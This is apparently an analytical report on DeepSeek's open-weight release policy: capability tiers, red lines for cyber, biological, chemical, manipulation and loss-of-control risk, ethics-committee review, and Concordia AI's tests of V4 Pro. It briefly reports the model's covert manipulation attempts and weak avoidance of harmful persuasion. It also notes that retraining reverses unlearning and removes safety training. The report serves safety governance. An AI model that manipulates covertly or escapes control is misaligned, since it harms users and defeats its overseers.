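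Defenders of marginal risk can reply that the careless rival caused the harm and that DeepSeek cannot undo it by withholding a weaker model. This reply is good if attackers already know about the rival's model and can run it, but less convincing if the model is hard to use, or if its developer takes it down after a few days and few people have copies. DeepSeek's release would then give anyone access to capabilities that only a few people had.

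L1 status does not oblige DeepSeek to publish anything. Liu and Cheng both report that the company will not release a model if it finds the remaining risk unacceptable, and neither limits this rule to the upper tiers. The rule could therefore block a release regardless of tier. Its value for L1 models depends on how thoroughly DeepSeek estimates their risk, because the company can't refuse a release over a danger it hasn't looked for.

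DeepSeek could close most of this gap with two small changes. It could require a red-line analysis for any model that has ever been in L2 or L3, even if a competitor's later release moves it down. It could also require one whenever the strongest open-weight model might have crossed a red line, since a model just below it might have crossed the line too. Neither change would affect the many L1 models that are far from any dangerous level.

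### When small additions accumulate

A series of releases can be dangerous even if each adds little risk. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a person with no training has a 10% chance of completing a dangerous laboratory procedure with the best open model available. Ten companies then publish models one after another, and each raises the chance by two percentage points. The chance is now 30%, although every company can truthfully say that its model added only two points.

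DeepSeek's tiers give some protection against this. An L1 model is weaker than one that people can already download, so it cannot raise the highest score in its domain. Each of the ten models in the example would be in L2 or L3 and would need a red-line analysis. If the red line were a 25% chance of success, the company whose model raised the chance from 24% to 26% should stop, however small its contribution.

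That only works if the other companies apply similar rules, or if DeepSeek happens to be the company whose turn comes at 24%. L1 releases can also add to the danger without raising the highest score. Twenty models slightly weaker than the leading one give attackers a choice of sizes, prices and languages, and give people who retrain models more to work with.

DeepSeek appears to have anticipated this objection. According to Cheng, its risk estimates must record a release's cumulative contribution to risk as well as its marginal one. They must also record how severe and how likely the harm would be, and how uncertain the estimate is and why.

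The press accounts do not give the starting point for the cumulative figure. If DeepSeek measures from the strongest open model on the day of each release, the total resets to zero each time and will always look small. A fixed starting point, such as the models available in December 2026, would show how much the danger had grown. The company would also have to decide how large a cumulative contribution is too large, since recording the total does not by itself prevent a release.

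### When developers wait for one another

Relative thresholds also make it easier to publish second than first. The first company to publish at a new level has to analyse the red lines, get approval and take the blame if something goes wrong. A competitor can then release a slightly weaker model as L1. Two cautious companies could each hold back a finished model, hoping that the other will publish first.

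This is not necessarily bad, because while both companies wait, nobody can download either model and defenders have more time to repair their systems. But the wait may end when a third, less cautious company publishes its model. Both waiting companies can then release theirs too, so the least cautious of the three will have set the date for all of them.

Companies also risk losing users by waiting, which should limit how much they do it. Developers adopt the first good model at a new level and build products on it, so a company that releases second may find that developers have already chosen another model. This applies strongly to DeepSeek, whose reputation depends on publishing impressive weights before others do. DeepSeek probably has more incentive to release first than to wait, at least while the red-line analysis is less of a burden than losing users to Alibaba would be.

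Zhao describes the reference set as models that the public can currently download, so DeepSeek cannot count a release it expects from a competitor, however confident it is about the competitor's plans. Counting expected releases would make the problem worse. Two developers with equally dangerous models might each predict that the other would publish within a month, conclude that their own release added nothing, and publish at once.

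### What DeepSeek left undecided about the reference sets

Guancha asks how DeepSeek will rate its next important model internally. The answer depends heavily on who chooses the reference models, and the press accounts do not name anyone. Suppose a university publishes a small model trained only to find software flaws, and it beats every general-purpose open model at this. Including it in the open-weight set would raise the cyberattack line and could move DeepSeek's next model from L2 to the less strict L1.

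The frontier set raises a similar problem because some developers offer their most capable models only to vetted customers, which is a controlled channel. If DeepSeek counts those models, the L3 line will be higher and fewer of its own models will reach it. But DeepSeek might be unable to test them and have to rely on their developers' published scores, which may come from tests with better tools or more attempts. Where DeepSeek can test a hosted model, filters may block some answers and make the model look weaker than it is. This would lower the L3 line and make DeepSeek's rule stricter.

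It is also unclear how often DeepSeek updates the sets. ChinaTechNews says the comparison is with the strongest downloadable model "available at the time", which could mean the time of testing, approval or publication. Using an old set would usually be more cautious, because it would leave out newer, stronger competitors and so keep the lines low. DeepSeek has a commercial reason to update the sets just before a release, because adding a new competitor might move its own model down a tier, and a fixed schedule would make this harder to do.

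The effort DeepSeek puts into testing each model matters as much as the choice of models. If its staff gave a competitor's model a hundred attempts at each task and their own model only one, the competitor's model would look stronger and DeepSeek's could be placed in L1. Putting more effort into its own model, as OpenAI did when it compared a retrained gpt-oss with unmodified rivals, would be safer. The press accounts do not mention a rule about equal effort or about scores that differ by less than the margin of error.

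DeepSeek's own published models may or may not count as references. Zhao's wording would include them, since the public can download them. The marginal-risk argument would too, because it makes no difference to an attacker who published a model. Counting them makes the rule more lenient. Suppose V4 scored 60 in some domain and the best open model from another company scored 50. A smaller DeepSeek model that scored 55 would be in L1 if V4 counted and in L2 or higher if it did not. If DeepSeek's own models count, one mistaken approval could make it easier for the company to publish every weaker model that followed.

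## Red lines, residual risk and the safety margin

A model in L2 or L3 needs a red-line analysis, in which staff compare the planned release with outcomes the company has decided must not happen. They estimate the residual risk, the risk that remains after accounting for the safety measures available in that release channel. The safety margin is the distance between the residual risk and the red line.

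### Where the red lines come from

DeepSeek borrowed its red lines, and Guancha reports that the analysis draws on the *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework 2.0* (Framework 2.0). Concordia AI and Shanghai AI Laboratory, a research institute, wrote the framework and published it in July 2026. The open-weight guide by Tse and colleagues followed in November as a companion.

In Framework 2.0, a red line is an unacceptable outcome. A yellow line is an early warning that a model is getting close to one, and a developer whose model reaches it should strengthen its safeguards. According to Guancha, DeepSeek uses five kinds of red line. Tse and colleagues list five subjects for which Framework 2.0 specifies red lines, and these are almost certainly the ones DeepSeek means:

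- cyber offence
- biological risks
- chemical risks
- large-scale persuasion and harmful manipulation
- loss of control

There are five kinds of red line for four risk domains because biology and chemistry share a domain but have separate red lines. In the analysis, weakness in one subject therefore cannot offset a dangerous ability in the other. A model in L1 for the whole domain, however, would not need the analysis.

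Press accounts of the policy give the subjects of the red lines but not their wording, so it is unclear how large a cyberattack would have to be to cross one. It is also unclear how closely DeepSeek follows the framework. Guancha uses the Chinese verb *cankao*, "to refer to", which leaves the company room to adapt what it borrowed.

Loss of control probably needs the most careful wording because it covers very different failures. According to ChinaTechNews, DeepSeek's loss-of-control domain includes both self-replication and self-improvement. A model might be far from able to copy itself to another server and still be very good at improving its own training. Shanghai AI Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025), which applied version 1.0 of the framework to seven areas, treated self-replication and AI research that runs without human control as separate areas.

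The press accounts do not mention yellow lines. *Towards AI-45° Law* (2024), an early proposal for using red and yellow lines together, suggested that models below a yellow line would need only basic testing. DeepSeek's L1 tier serves a similar purpose, but its upper limit is based only on how good the best downloadable model is, not on how close a model is to causing serious harm.

### The three parts of a red-line scenario

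Guancha reports that DeepSeek defines the risk along three dimensions: deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. These would combine in a hypothetical cyberattack where someone disables the computers that run a country's container ports and no ship can unload for two weeks.

The deployment environment is the setting in which people use the model, including the regulations that apply, the infrastructure that depends on the model and the oversight available. In the ports example, it matters whether the attacker uses DeepSeek's website, where staff may notice the requests, or a downloaded copy on a private machine. It also matters how the ports' own systems are set up. One flaw may be enough to stop all the ports if they run the same old software, but the same attack might disrupt them for only an afternoon if each has a backup that works offline.

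A threat source is anyone or anything that could set off the harm, and the obvious one here is a gang that wants a ransom. Tse and colleagues divide potential users of an open model into ordinary users, skilled developers, professional teams and well-resourced groups. They warn against assessing each group separately, because a skilled group can pass an altered model to an unskilled one. Threat sources also include accidents and faults in the model. For example, a port might let an AI agent repair its scheduling software, and the agent might install a faulty change at every terminal.

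Enabling capabilities are those that make the scenario possible when the model runs without additional safeguards. Tse and colleagues emphasize bottleneck capabilities, without which the attack would fail. If gangs can already break into a single port, a model that helps them do so adds little. The bottleneck might be sustaining an attack on thirty networks at once, which would normally take more skilled people than a gang has.

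The bottleneck also depends on the threat source. DeepSeek's V4 Pro can help users find and exploit software flaws but cannot carry out a complete attack on a live target by itself, according to Concordia AI's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 Systemic Risk Assessment* (2026). That limitation would stop an amateur who relied on the model for everything. It would matter much less to a professional gang, whose members could do the remaining steps themselves.

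A useful red line therefore has to cover all three dimensions. "The model must not be able to attack ports" is too vague to test. "A small gang without specialist training must not be able to close a country's ports with a downloaded copy" is much better, because evaluators then know to test without guardrails, whom to imagine using the model, and what those users would need it to do.

Tse and colleagues add a fourth dimension for open models, societal resilience, which is how well a society can withstand and recover from the harm. A release crosses their threshold when the other three dimensions together create more risk than society can absorb. A model too dangerous to publish in March could therefore be acceptable in September, after the ports had repaired their software. Guancha lists only three dimensions for DeepSeek, but the company could still count the ports' defences as part of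 the deployment environment.

### The five items in a risk estimate

According to Cheng, DeepSeek estimates risk by combining its test results with a model of how harm could occur, and records five items. The policy calls for an explicit judgement of the severity and likelihood of each identified harm. The table shows the five items for the ports scenario, with invented numbers.

| Item | What it means | Ports example |
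|---|---|---|
| Severity | How bad the outcome would be | Two weeks without container traffic, costing $4 billion |
| Likelihood | How probable it is after the release | 3.8% a year |
| Uncertainty and its sources | How wrong the estimate could be, and why | Between 3% and 7%, because nobody knows how many gangs would try and the test networks were small |
| Marginal contribution | What this release adds | 0.8 percentage points, up from 3% |
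| Cumulative contribution | What this and earlier releases have added together | 2.3 points since December 2026, when the chance was 1.5% |

Severity and likelihood need separate entries because a single combined figure can hide the risk of a catastrophe. A 1% chance of losing $4 billion and a 40% chance of losing $100 million both have an expected loss of $40 million. A country can recover fairly easily from the smaller loss, even if it happens often, but the larger one could bankrupt firms that had nothing to do with AI.

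Recording the sources of uncertainty helps DeepSeek decide what to do next. If the range is wide because the test networks were small, evaluators can build larger ones. If it is wide because nobody knows how many criminals would try, more testing will not help much, and the company has to decide how cautious to be.

One source of uncertainty with open weights is how long the model's safety training will last once other people have them. Tse and colleagues point out that the methods for testing this can make safeguards look more durable than they are. They conclude that estimates of residual risk are less certain for an open model than for one behind an API, and that developers should account for this when they use the estimates.

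The marginal and cumulative figures matter most when DeepSeek compares a release with the red line. Suppose the line for the ports attack is a 5% chance per year. If DeepSeek counts only the 0.8 points that this release adds, the margin is 4.2 points. Five more releases of the same size would each have the same margin, but together they would raise the yearly chance from 3.8% to 7.8%.

If DeepSeek compares the line with the total chance instead, the margin is 1.2 points. The next release of that size would raise the chance to 4.6%, and the one after that to 5.4%, so DeepSeek would have to hold back the second. The total is the better figure because a red line describes an outcome, and an attack on a port does the same harm whichever model helped the attackers. The policy requires DeepSeek to record the cumulative contribution, but it is unclear from the press accounts which figure DeepSeek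 compares with the line.

Tse and colleagues also recommend that developers periodically review whether cumulative trends in capability have changed the right threshold for release. That makes sense if the original threshold rested on assumptions that no longer hold, such as that few gangs could afford the computers to run a large model. A review could also become an excuse to raise the threshold each time releases approached it, so DeepSeek would need to record its reasons for any change.

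### What the L3 rule requires

According to Cheng, DeepSeek may not publish the weights of an L3 model unless the red-line analysis shows an internally documented safety margin between the residual risk and the red line. A result just below the red line is not enough. DeepSeek may still decide against a release that meets this condition.

Guancha, Liu and TechNode report that the margin must be "sufficient". Cheng and Phoenix omit the word when they state the rule, although Cheng elsewhere explains the margin as enough room below the red line. Without "sufficient", any margin would satisfy the rule, even a tenth of a percentage point. DeepSeek probably did require a sufficient margin, since three accounts include the word and a margin too small to provide safety would be pointless.

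None of the accounts mentions a documented margin as a condition for L2. If L2 has no such condition, a model whose estimated risk is just below a red line could qualify for release at L2 but not at L3. This difference is reasonable if risk estimates are more likely to be wrong for the most capable models.

Whether there is a margin can depend on how a company treats uncertainty. In the ports example, the best estimate of 3.8% is 1.2 points below the 5% line, but the top of the range, 7%, is two points above it. A company could therefore publish if it used the best estimate but not if it used the top of the range. Using the top of the range suits open weights better, because DeepSeek could not recall the model if the true figure turned out to be 7%.

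Tse and colleagues also recommend setting misuse thresholds at a lower level of capability for open models than for hosted ones, because more people can alter an open model and there are fewer controls on its use. They do not extend this to loss of control, since they found no substantial evidence that publishing weights increases that risk. DeepSeek still tests open-weight candidates for loss of control, which is sensible while there is so little evidence either way.

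### What outsiders can check

An internal record has some value even if the public never sees it. Someone at DeepSeek has to write down the reasons for a release, and colleagues can challenge those reasons. If the model later causes harm, investigators who obtain the record can see whether the company missed the danger or knew about it and released the model anyway. They can also check the record when people involved say they had doubts at the time.

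Cheng reports that DeepSeek must use the model card for each release to confirm that it evaluated the model under the policy, name the risk domains covered, and summarise the test results, the main conclusions and the reasons for releasing the model. Readers can check whether DeepSeek published this statement and whether its reasons make sense. Once the weights are public, researchers can also repeat the tests, but by then it is too late to stop the release.

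Readers cannot check the safety margin. ChinaTechNews notes that DeepSeek did not commit to publishing the full analysis, and the required contents that Cheng lists include neither the size of the margin nor the model's tier. Readers might therefore not know whether the L3 rule applied to a release, let alone whether DeepSeek followed it. They also could not tell whether staff wrote the analysis before the decision or afterwards to justify it.

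DeepSeek has a good reason to keep some of this secret. A full analysis of the ports scenario would describe which steps of the attack the model can do and which one it still fails at, which would help a gang. But the company could publish the tier, the method and the approximate size of the margin without revealing those details, and let an outside auditor read the rest.

### The case for expert judgement

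DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits, according to ChinaTechNews. The best argument for this is that nobody has the data to set good limits. Engineers can load sample lift cables until they snap and then require cables several times stronger than a lift's heaviest load needs, but nobody can run a thousand attacks on real ports to find out how often they succeed with a new model's help. In practice, the 3.8% in the example would come from multiplying several guesses.

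Developers also have to plan for dangers that do not exist yet. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) describes this as a challenge absent from traditional risk management. A limit based on last year's methods of attack might miss a new one, but an expert could at least notice that something had changed.

Even with perfect estimates, companies would have to agree on how much risk to accept. METR (2025) compared company policies and noted no consensus on an acceptable level. Tse and colleagues recommend judging their four dimensions together instead of testing each one separately. This avoids a common failure of numerical limits, in which a company trains a model to score just below the limit without making it much safer.

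But uncertainty is also a reason for caution. *Concordia AI at the AI Seoul Summit* reports that Brian Tse, Concordia AI's chief executive, argued at the 2024 summit that the high uncertainty about AI calls for the precautionary principle and international agreement on red lines. If DeepSeek knows little about a model's risk, it should want a wider margin. It should also define "sufficient", even if it is unsure of the right number.

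### Whether an unquantified margin can bind DeepSeek

A rule binds a company only if the company could break it and somebody could tell. DeepSeek would clearly break the L3 rule if it published the weights without doing the analysis or recording a margin. It is much harder to see how it could break the requirement that the margin be sufficient, because even a thin margin meets the company's standard if its experts judge it sufficient. Liu's doubt about rules that a company writes for itself applies especially to the word "sufficient", which DeepSeek can interpret as it likes.

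The margin could also shrink gradually. Managers under pressure to release a flagship model might accept a slightly smaller margin than last time, and do so again a year later. Staff could compare the decisions and see the trend if the margin were recorded as a number, but records that use descriptions such as "adequate" could look identical for years while the margin disappeared.

Some organisations have quantified parts of the problem. xAI, the American developer, defines catastrophic misuse with thresholds for expected deaths and economic damage, according to Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Identification* (2025). Concordia AI, which co-wrote the framework DeepSeek uses, runs a platform that gives models numerical risk indices. In August 2026, its newsletter *AI Safety in China* reported that the indices had risen severalfold and several models had crossed a key threshold.

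These figures are useful, but neither measures a safety margin. xAI's thresholds define how bad an event must be to count as a catastrophe, but they don't show how close a model is to causing one. An index can rank models by risk without showing how likely any of them is to close a port. Cheng lists measuring the margin among the problems the whole industry still has to solve.

DeepSeek could make the rule much more binding without claiming to know exact probabilities. Before testing a model, the company's experts could write down which results would mean the safety margin was insufficient. For the ports scenario, one such result might be that the model, with its refusals removed, takes over a simulated port network without help at least once in twenty attempts. Choosing that test would still require judgement, but the experts would make that judgement before they knew how the new flagship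 had performed. Press accounts of the policy mention no such commitment.

Someone other than the developer could also set and enforce the limit. The Global Call for AI Red Lines, a campaign that started in September 2025, asked governments to coordinate on enforceable boundaries for AI, according to The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026). Governments would face the same measurement problems, but they would not be deciding whether to release their own product.

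### When the remaining risk is unacceptable

If DeepSeek finds the residual risk unacceptable, it will not go ahead with the release. Phoenix gives three examples of what DeepSeek may do instead: pause the release, substitute another version of the model, or remove the dangerous capability.

A pause is the easiest option to carry out, but it does not make the model safer. It helps if DeepSeek uses the time to improve the safeguards, or if defenders use it to repair the flaws the model can find. The guide by Tse and colleagues also requires a model that crosses a red line to stay unreleased until the developer has re-evaluated it. Without a similar requirement, a pause at DeepSeek could end merely because a competitor had published a stronger model and the paused model had fallen to L1.

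Substituting another version could mean publishing a smaller model, or one from an earlier stage of training. Users would still get a model to download, and DeepSeek could keep the strongest version on its servers if the hosted service passed its own assessment. The substitute needs its own tests because a smaller model trained on the larger one's answers might also have learned the dangerous skill, and it would run on cheaper computers.

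Removing a dangerous capability after training is difficult. Tse and colleagues report that "unlearning" methods, which try to make a finished model forget something, tend to hide the knowledge instead of deleting it. Researchers have broken some of the best methods by training the model further on as few as ten unrelated examples. A removal that outsiders can reverse with so little training should hardly count when DeepSeek estimates the residual risk of releasing the weights.

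Filtering dangerous material out of the training data works better than patching a model afterwards. In studies that Tse and colleagues cite, models trained on filtered data resisted harmful retraining far more strongly than patched models and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But a user can still give such a model the missing information, for example by connecting it to a search tool. And if DeepSeek discovered the problem just before release, it would have to train the model again from an early stage, which is expensive.

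Filtering also probably works better for some red lines than for others. A developer can leave out papers on dangerous viruses and still have a good general assistant. It would be much harder to remove the ability to attack computers from a model that people use for programming, because finding a flaw to repair it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit it.

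## Who approves a release and what protection remains afterwards

After DeepSeek estimates a model's risk through a red-line analysis, it must decide whether to publish the model. An internal ethics committee makes that decision for the more capable models. If the committee wrongly approves a release, DeepSeek can close a hosted service the next day, but once people have downloaded the model, the only protection left is whatever safeguards the developers built into it and whatever they told its users.

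### The ethics committee

DeepSeek has an AI Science and Technology Ethics Committee, which it disclosed for the first time in this policy, according to Cheng. The committee has at least seven members, including a chair and two deputy chairs. Seven is also the minimum under China's rules for such bodies. The members come from management and from the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams, and the committee may invite outside experts when necessary.

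Guancha reports that the committee oversees how the company carries out the policy, considers major revisions to it, and receives risk assessments and reports of serious incidents. Cheng, Liu and Phoenix say the committee both supervises and implements the policy, which would mean it partly supervises itself if that wording is accurate.

Liu and ChinaTechNews both report that DeepSeek needs the committee's approval to publish the weights of any model in L2 or L3. Cheng adds that the approval must be explicit, so DeepSeek presumably can't treat the lack of a reply as consent. It is less clear whether a hosted service also needs approval. Liu mentions approval only for open weights, but Cheng lists it as a general condition for L2 and limits only the guardrail-free test and staged release to downloadable models.

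Models in L1 don't need the committee's approval, so whoever assigns the tier also decides whether the committee votes. If evaluators mistakenly placed a dangerous model in L1, DeepSeek could publish it without a vote. The committee receives risk assessments and might notice the mistake, but only if the assessment arrives before the release. A simple precaution would be for the committee to confirm every borderline L1 classification.

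### How independent the committee is

Suppose each of the seven teams sends one person. The model, product and operations members have spent months preparing a launch. The safety, legal and policy members are there largely to think about what could go wrong. If the two groups split, the manager has the deciding vote. A simple majority could then approve a release over the objections of the only member whose main job is safety. Real committees are less predictable than this, and a model developer may be the first to see a danger.

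The voting rule therefore matters a great deal. The same seven people would make a much stricter committee if the safety member had to agree to every release. None of the press accounts specifies the voting rule, who appoints the members, or whether an invited expert can vote or only advise.

The members also depend on DeepSeek for their jobs. Liang Wenfeng, its founder, still controls the company, according to a Yicai headline of 19 November about a funding round with 31 backers. No account of the policy describes an outside body with a veto, or anything that would stop Liang from overruling the committee or replacing a member who voted against a release.

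ChinaTechNews reports a strict organisational separation between the teams that evaluate models and the teams that manage releases, which would be a useful safeguard. No other report mentions it, not even Cheng's, which is more detailed on almost everything else. ChinaTechNews is not always reliable on details, since it also places DeepSeek in Beijing instead of Hangzhou. It may still be right about the separation, because the arrangement is common and other journalists could easily have missed it in a 12-page document.

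If the separation exists, it protects the measurements more than the decision. An evaluator who doesn't report to the launch manager is freer to record a bad result. But staff from the safety, model and product teams then sit on the same committee, where those who want to launch can argue that the result is tolerable. The separation would also protect little if the evaluator and the launch manager both reported to an executive whose bonus or reputation depended on the launch date.

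### The case for internal review

There are good reasons to let employees make this decision. They can examine an unreleased model and discuss exactly which step of an attack it has learned without the weights or the details leaving the company. They can also have the training data changed if they hear about a problem during training, whereas an outside panel that first sees the finished model can only approve or reject it.

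Including the model and product teams has advantages too. The product team knows who uses the models and for what, and the model team knows whether a poor test result reflects a real limit or a badly configured tool. A committee of only safety specialists would have to ask them for this information, and might find it easier to reject a model than to work out how to fix it.

Outside reviewers aren't necessarily independent either. If DeepSeek chose them, paid them and could decline to invite them again, they would have reason to agree with it. OpenAI also relied on an internal group to decide that gpt-oss was safe to publish.

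These arguments justify having an internal committee better than they justify having no other check. DeepSeek could keep the same seven members and give one outside expert the right to delay an L3 release by a month. The expert could read the analysis at the company's offices to protect its secrets. This would be a small change to the written policy, since the committee can already invite experts, but it would let someone who doesn't work for Liang delay a release.

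### The three layers of protection

Cheng describes three layers of safety measures. DeepSeek builds the first into the model. Before training, staff check the sources of the data and clean and filter the text. Later they train the model on labelled examples of good behaviour and with reinforcement learning. The second layer is the guardrails around the hosted service. The third applies to open-weight releases and consists of the model card, the licence and terms of use, and monitoring after publication.

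Their effect on a downloaded copy varies a great deal:

| Measure | On DeepSeek's servers | On a downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | Works | Works until someone teaches the model the missing knowledge or connects it to a search tool |
| Safety training | Works | Works until someone retrains the model |
| Guardrails | Work, and DeepSeek can update them | Absent, unless the user installs some |
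| Model card | Informs users | Informs users who read it |
| Licence and terms of use | DeepSeek can close an account | DeepSeek would have to identify the user and go to court |
| Monitoring | DeepSeek can see requests | DeepSeek sees only what people report or publish |

Only data filtering and safety training change what a downloaded model will do for a determined criminal. The other measures help people who already want to behave well, such as a hospital that learns of a weakness from the model card and adds its own filter. They do little against the attacks that the red lines describe.

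### Filtering dangerous knowledge from the training data

Safety training leaves dangerous knowledge in the weights, but data filtering removes dangerous material from the training data before the model can learn it, so an attacker has to find that material and train the model on it.

Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tested how much harder this makes an attack in *Deep Ignorance* (2025). They trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. Some were trained on unfiltered text, and others on text from which the researchers had removed documents that could teach knowledge relevant to biological weapons. To find these documents, they searched for suspicious terms, then used a small language model to select which of the matching documents to discard. This screening took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

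The researchers then trained the finished models on text about biological threats, as a malicious downloader would. The filtered models substantially resisted up to 10,000 training steps on 300 million tokens (fragments of text), more than ten times the resistance achieved by existing methods that add protection to a finished model. Filtering did not measurably harm performance on unrelated tasks.

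Three hundred million tokens is roughly the text of two thousand books. A handful of high-end chips could process that much text for a model of this size in about a day, so the computing would stop few attackers. Collecting that much relevant biology text is harder. Filtering should therefore stop an amateur who downloads a model and a small set of harmful examples, but it would be a much smaller obstacle for a government laboratory with its own library.

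It is uncertain how well the result applies to DeepSeek's models. V3, the company's flagship model in late 2024, has 671 billion weights, almost a hundred times as many as the models in the experiment. Larger models tend to learn more from each example and may work out missing facts from related ones, so they could recover the knowledge faster. The researchers also measured biological knowledge mostly with exam-style questions, which are only a rough guide to whether someone could make a weapon.

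Search tools are a more immediate problem. O'Brien and colleagues found that a filtered model could still use dangerous information if someone put it in the prompt. OpenAI had also filtered dangerous biology from gpt-oss's training data, yet the retrained model still did better with a web browser. Filtering therefore protects better against knowledge that is hard to find online than against knowledge that is public but scattered.

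DeepSeek may not filter for this purpose at all. Developers routinely remove duplicates, spam and illegal material from training data, and Cheng's description could refer only to that. Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, from December 2025, quotes the company as saying that it uses "technical methods to acquire and filter" public data, but the phrase does not make the filter's purpose clear. A company that removed papers on dangerous viruses would have good reason to mention it, because the claim would reassure people and reveal little to attackers.

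### Measures that remain effective after release

The most useful L2 condition is probably the one that gives priority to measures that still work after release, because it discourages the company from working on guardrails that people who download the weights will never run. With a fixed budget, staff should filter the training data before they improve the website's filter.

DeepSeek assigns a tier only after testing, when it is too late to filter the training data without training the model again. Staff could still improve the model's refusals, which is easier than filtering the data, but refusals are also easier to remove than the effects of filtering.

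If DeepSeek expects its next flagship to match the best open model, it should avoid this by filtering the data as though the model were already in L2. But the rule as Cheng reports it does not require such filtering, because it applies only to candidates for release.

### Licences and terms of use

Cheng reports that the licence and terms of use cover the harms in all four risk domains. This is hard to reconcile with DeepSeek's usual MIT licence, which does not forbid any use.

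DeepSeek could be referring to the terms for its website and API, where it can forbid whatever it likes. It could also attach separate terms to future weights, or stop using the MIT licence for some models. The first version of V3 had a stricter licence that prohibited military use, among other things, but DeepSeek used the MIT licence for later versions. ChinaTechNews expects the permissive licence to stay.

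A licence that bans cyberattacks would not deter a gang already committing a crime, but it would matter more to companies that run open models for paying customers. A hosting company with a legal department would not want to breach its licence, and it could add its own guardrails to the model. Since many people use open models through such companies instead of buying the hardware, suitable licence terms could restore some of the protection lost when the weights leave DeepSeek's servers.

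### Staged release

A staged release is meant to let the developer learn from each stage before starting the next. In 2019, OpenAI published the smallest of four versions of GPT-2 in February and the largest in November, and looked for signs of misuse in between. DeepSeek could stage access instead of model size, starting with the hosted service, then giving the weights to a few security firms, and offering the public download last.

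The order matters because only the early stages are reversible. While a model is hosted, DeepSeek can see what people ask it for, including the requests that its filters block. If several hundred users try to make the model attack industrial control systems, and some get useful answers past the filter, the committee has evidence that no laboratory test could have provided. It can then keep the weights private with almost no disruption to legitimate users.

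DeepSeek would learn little from a hosted stage about how quickly retraining removes the model's refusals, because users can't retrain a hosted model freely. Giving the weights to trusted testers would fill that gap, but the weights could leak. Meta offered its LLaMA model to approved researchers in February 2023, and within about a week someone had posted the weights on a public forum. Giving private copies to more people makes a stage meant to be reversible more like a full release.

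Staged release also benefits DeepSeek commercially, since the company can earn money from the hosted service while it waits to release the weights. That income makes the delay affordable but also gives the company a reason to extend it. A published timetable would help if it set a deadline for the committee to either approve the download or explain why not. None of the accounts mentions how long a stage should last or what result should end it.

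### Monitoring after the download

After a release, DeepSeek continues to follow public reports and research about the model, and people can report problems through its published contact channels. This is a sensible way to learn about weaknesses that outside researchers find, but it works poorly for detecting crimes, because criminals who successfully use a downloaded model will not disclose it, and investigators may never find out which model they used.

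When a serious report arrives, DeepSeek can't repair existing copies of the weights, but its staff can test the next model for the reported weakness, change the guardrails on the hosted version, and warn the companies that run the weights for others. If the problem is bad enough, the committee should receive an incident report, and it could conclude that its earlier estimate of residual risk was too low. That conclusion ought to affect later approvals, particularly of models trained in the same way.

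### What each model card must disclose

DeepSeek promises a model card with every release of a general-purpose model, and a longer technical report where appropriate. According to Cheng, these documents must contain at least:

- the model's name, version, release date and provider
- its architecture, the kinds of input and output it handles, the length of text it can process and its number of parameters, or weights
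- the release channels and licence conditions
- its intended uses and known limitations
- a description of the data used in all stages of training, and how DeepSeek handled personal information in it
- the statement confirming that DeepSeek assessed the model under the policy, with its findings and the reasons for release

Most of the list is ordinary product information that DeepSeek's users need anyway. The last item matters most for safety. The findings must include results from outside evaluators, so DeepSeek could not properly leave out an unfavourable external test. A false statement would also be easier to hold against the company than silence, because somebody could later check it against internal records.

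The item on training data could contain very little information. Stanford CRFM gave DeepSeek a score of zero for disclosing how it acquires data, although the company had said that the base model for V3 learned from "plain web pages and e-books". A description like that might satisfy the policy, but readers could not tell from it whether the model had learned from papers on nerve agents.

DeepSeek publishes model cards only for the models it releases. If the committee rejects a model, the public may never hear of it, so outsiders can't tell how often the committee refuses a release, or whether it ever has. DeepSeek could publish a yearly count of approvals, refusals and delays without describing any of the models.

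DeepSeek reportedly took the policy off its website, but the next model card will help show whether the company still follows it. If the card contains the confirmation statement, DeepSeek is probably still using the policy. A missing statement would mean that DeepSeek had either dropped the requirement or failed to meet it.

### Protecting unreleased weights from theft

Withholding a model works only if nobody steals it. Cheng reports that DeepSeek applies cybersecurity protection to its models and the systems they run on to prevent unauthorised access, unauthorised release and theft of the weights. The details are not public, which is normal, since describing the defences would help a thief.

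Theft could be worse than an ordinary open release. The thieves would have a model without guardrails, while defenders would have no copy to study and might not know about the theft. The risk is also greatest for the models that the policy restricts most, because an L3 model that stays on DeepSeek's servers is more valuable to steal than one that anybody can download. A hacker could completely undo the committee's decision, and so could a careless employee who copied the file to the wrong place.

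## What the tests of DeepSeek V4 Pro show about the policy

Press accounts of the policy don't give a tier for any existing DeepSeek model. However, the company had recently paid for tests that resemble a trial run of the policy. Concordia AI published them on 25 November, eight days before the policy appeared. They covered V4 Pro 0813, the August version of DeepSeek's flagship model. The results are detailed enough to estimate the model's tier and to consider whether the review for that tier would address the model's worst faults.

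### How Concordia tested the model

Concordia AI designed the tests and ran them through the API, so it saw only the model's inputs and outputs. It tested V4 Pro with and without additional guardrails. It compared V4 Pro with the April version, V4 Pro 0424, and with three rivals: GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3, from the Chinese developers Z.AI and Moonshot AI, and OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol. The two Chinese rivals are open-weight models and GPT 5.6 Sol is not, so the comparison resembles DeepSeek's two reference sets on a small scale.

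The full report has 84 pages and covers 36 evaluations, according to Le Monde Informatique's *DeepSeek V4 Pro* (2026). Sixteen measured what the model can do, 13 measured what it tends to do, and seven measured how well its safeguards resist attack. These three groups correspond fairly closely to the three questions DeepSeek's own evaluators must answer under the policy.

DeepSeek had launched the model on 13 August, more than three months before the results came, so they could not affect the launch. Tencent timed its tests better in November, when it had two safety firms test its Hy4 model before release (Stan, 2026, *DeepSeek tests whether V4 Pro could escape control*).

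### Results in the five areas

Concordia treated biology and chemistry as separate areas, for a total of five. The table combines Concordia's findings with some details from Le Monde Informatique.

| Area | Main concern | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Cyber offence | Helps users find and exploit software flaws | Can't complete an attack on a live target by itself, and struggles with long chains of actions |
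| Biology | Beats human baselines on some tests, and may help with laboratory problems and with reading DNA and protein sequences | The results don't show that it could help with every stage of making a weapon |
| Chemistry | Knows a lot of chemistry | Trails the best models tested in advanced reasoning and knowledge of hazardous compounds |
| Harmful manipulation | Less inclined than the other models to avoid persuasion on harmful topics | Its covert attempts are easier to spot than its predecessor's |
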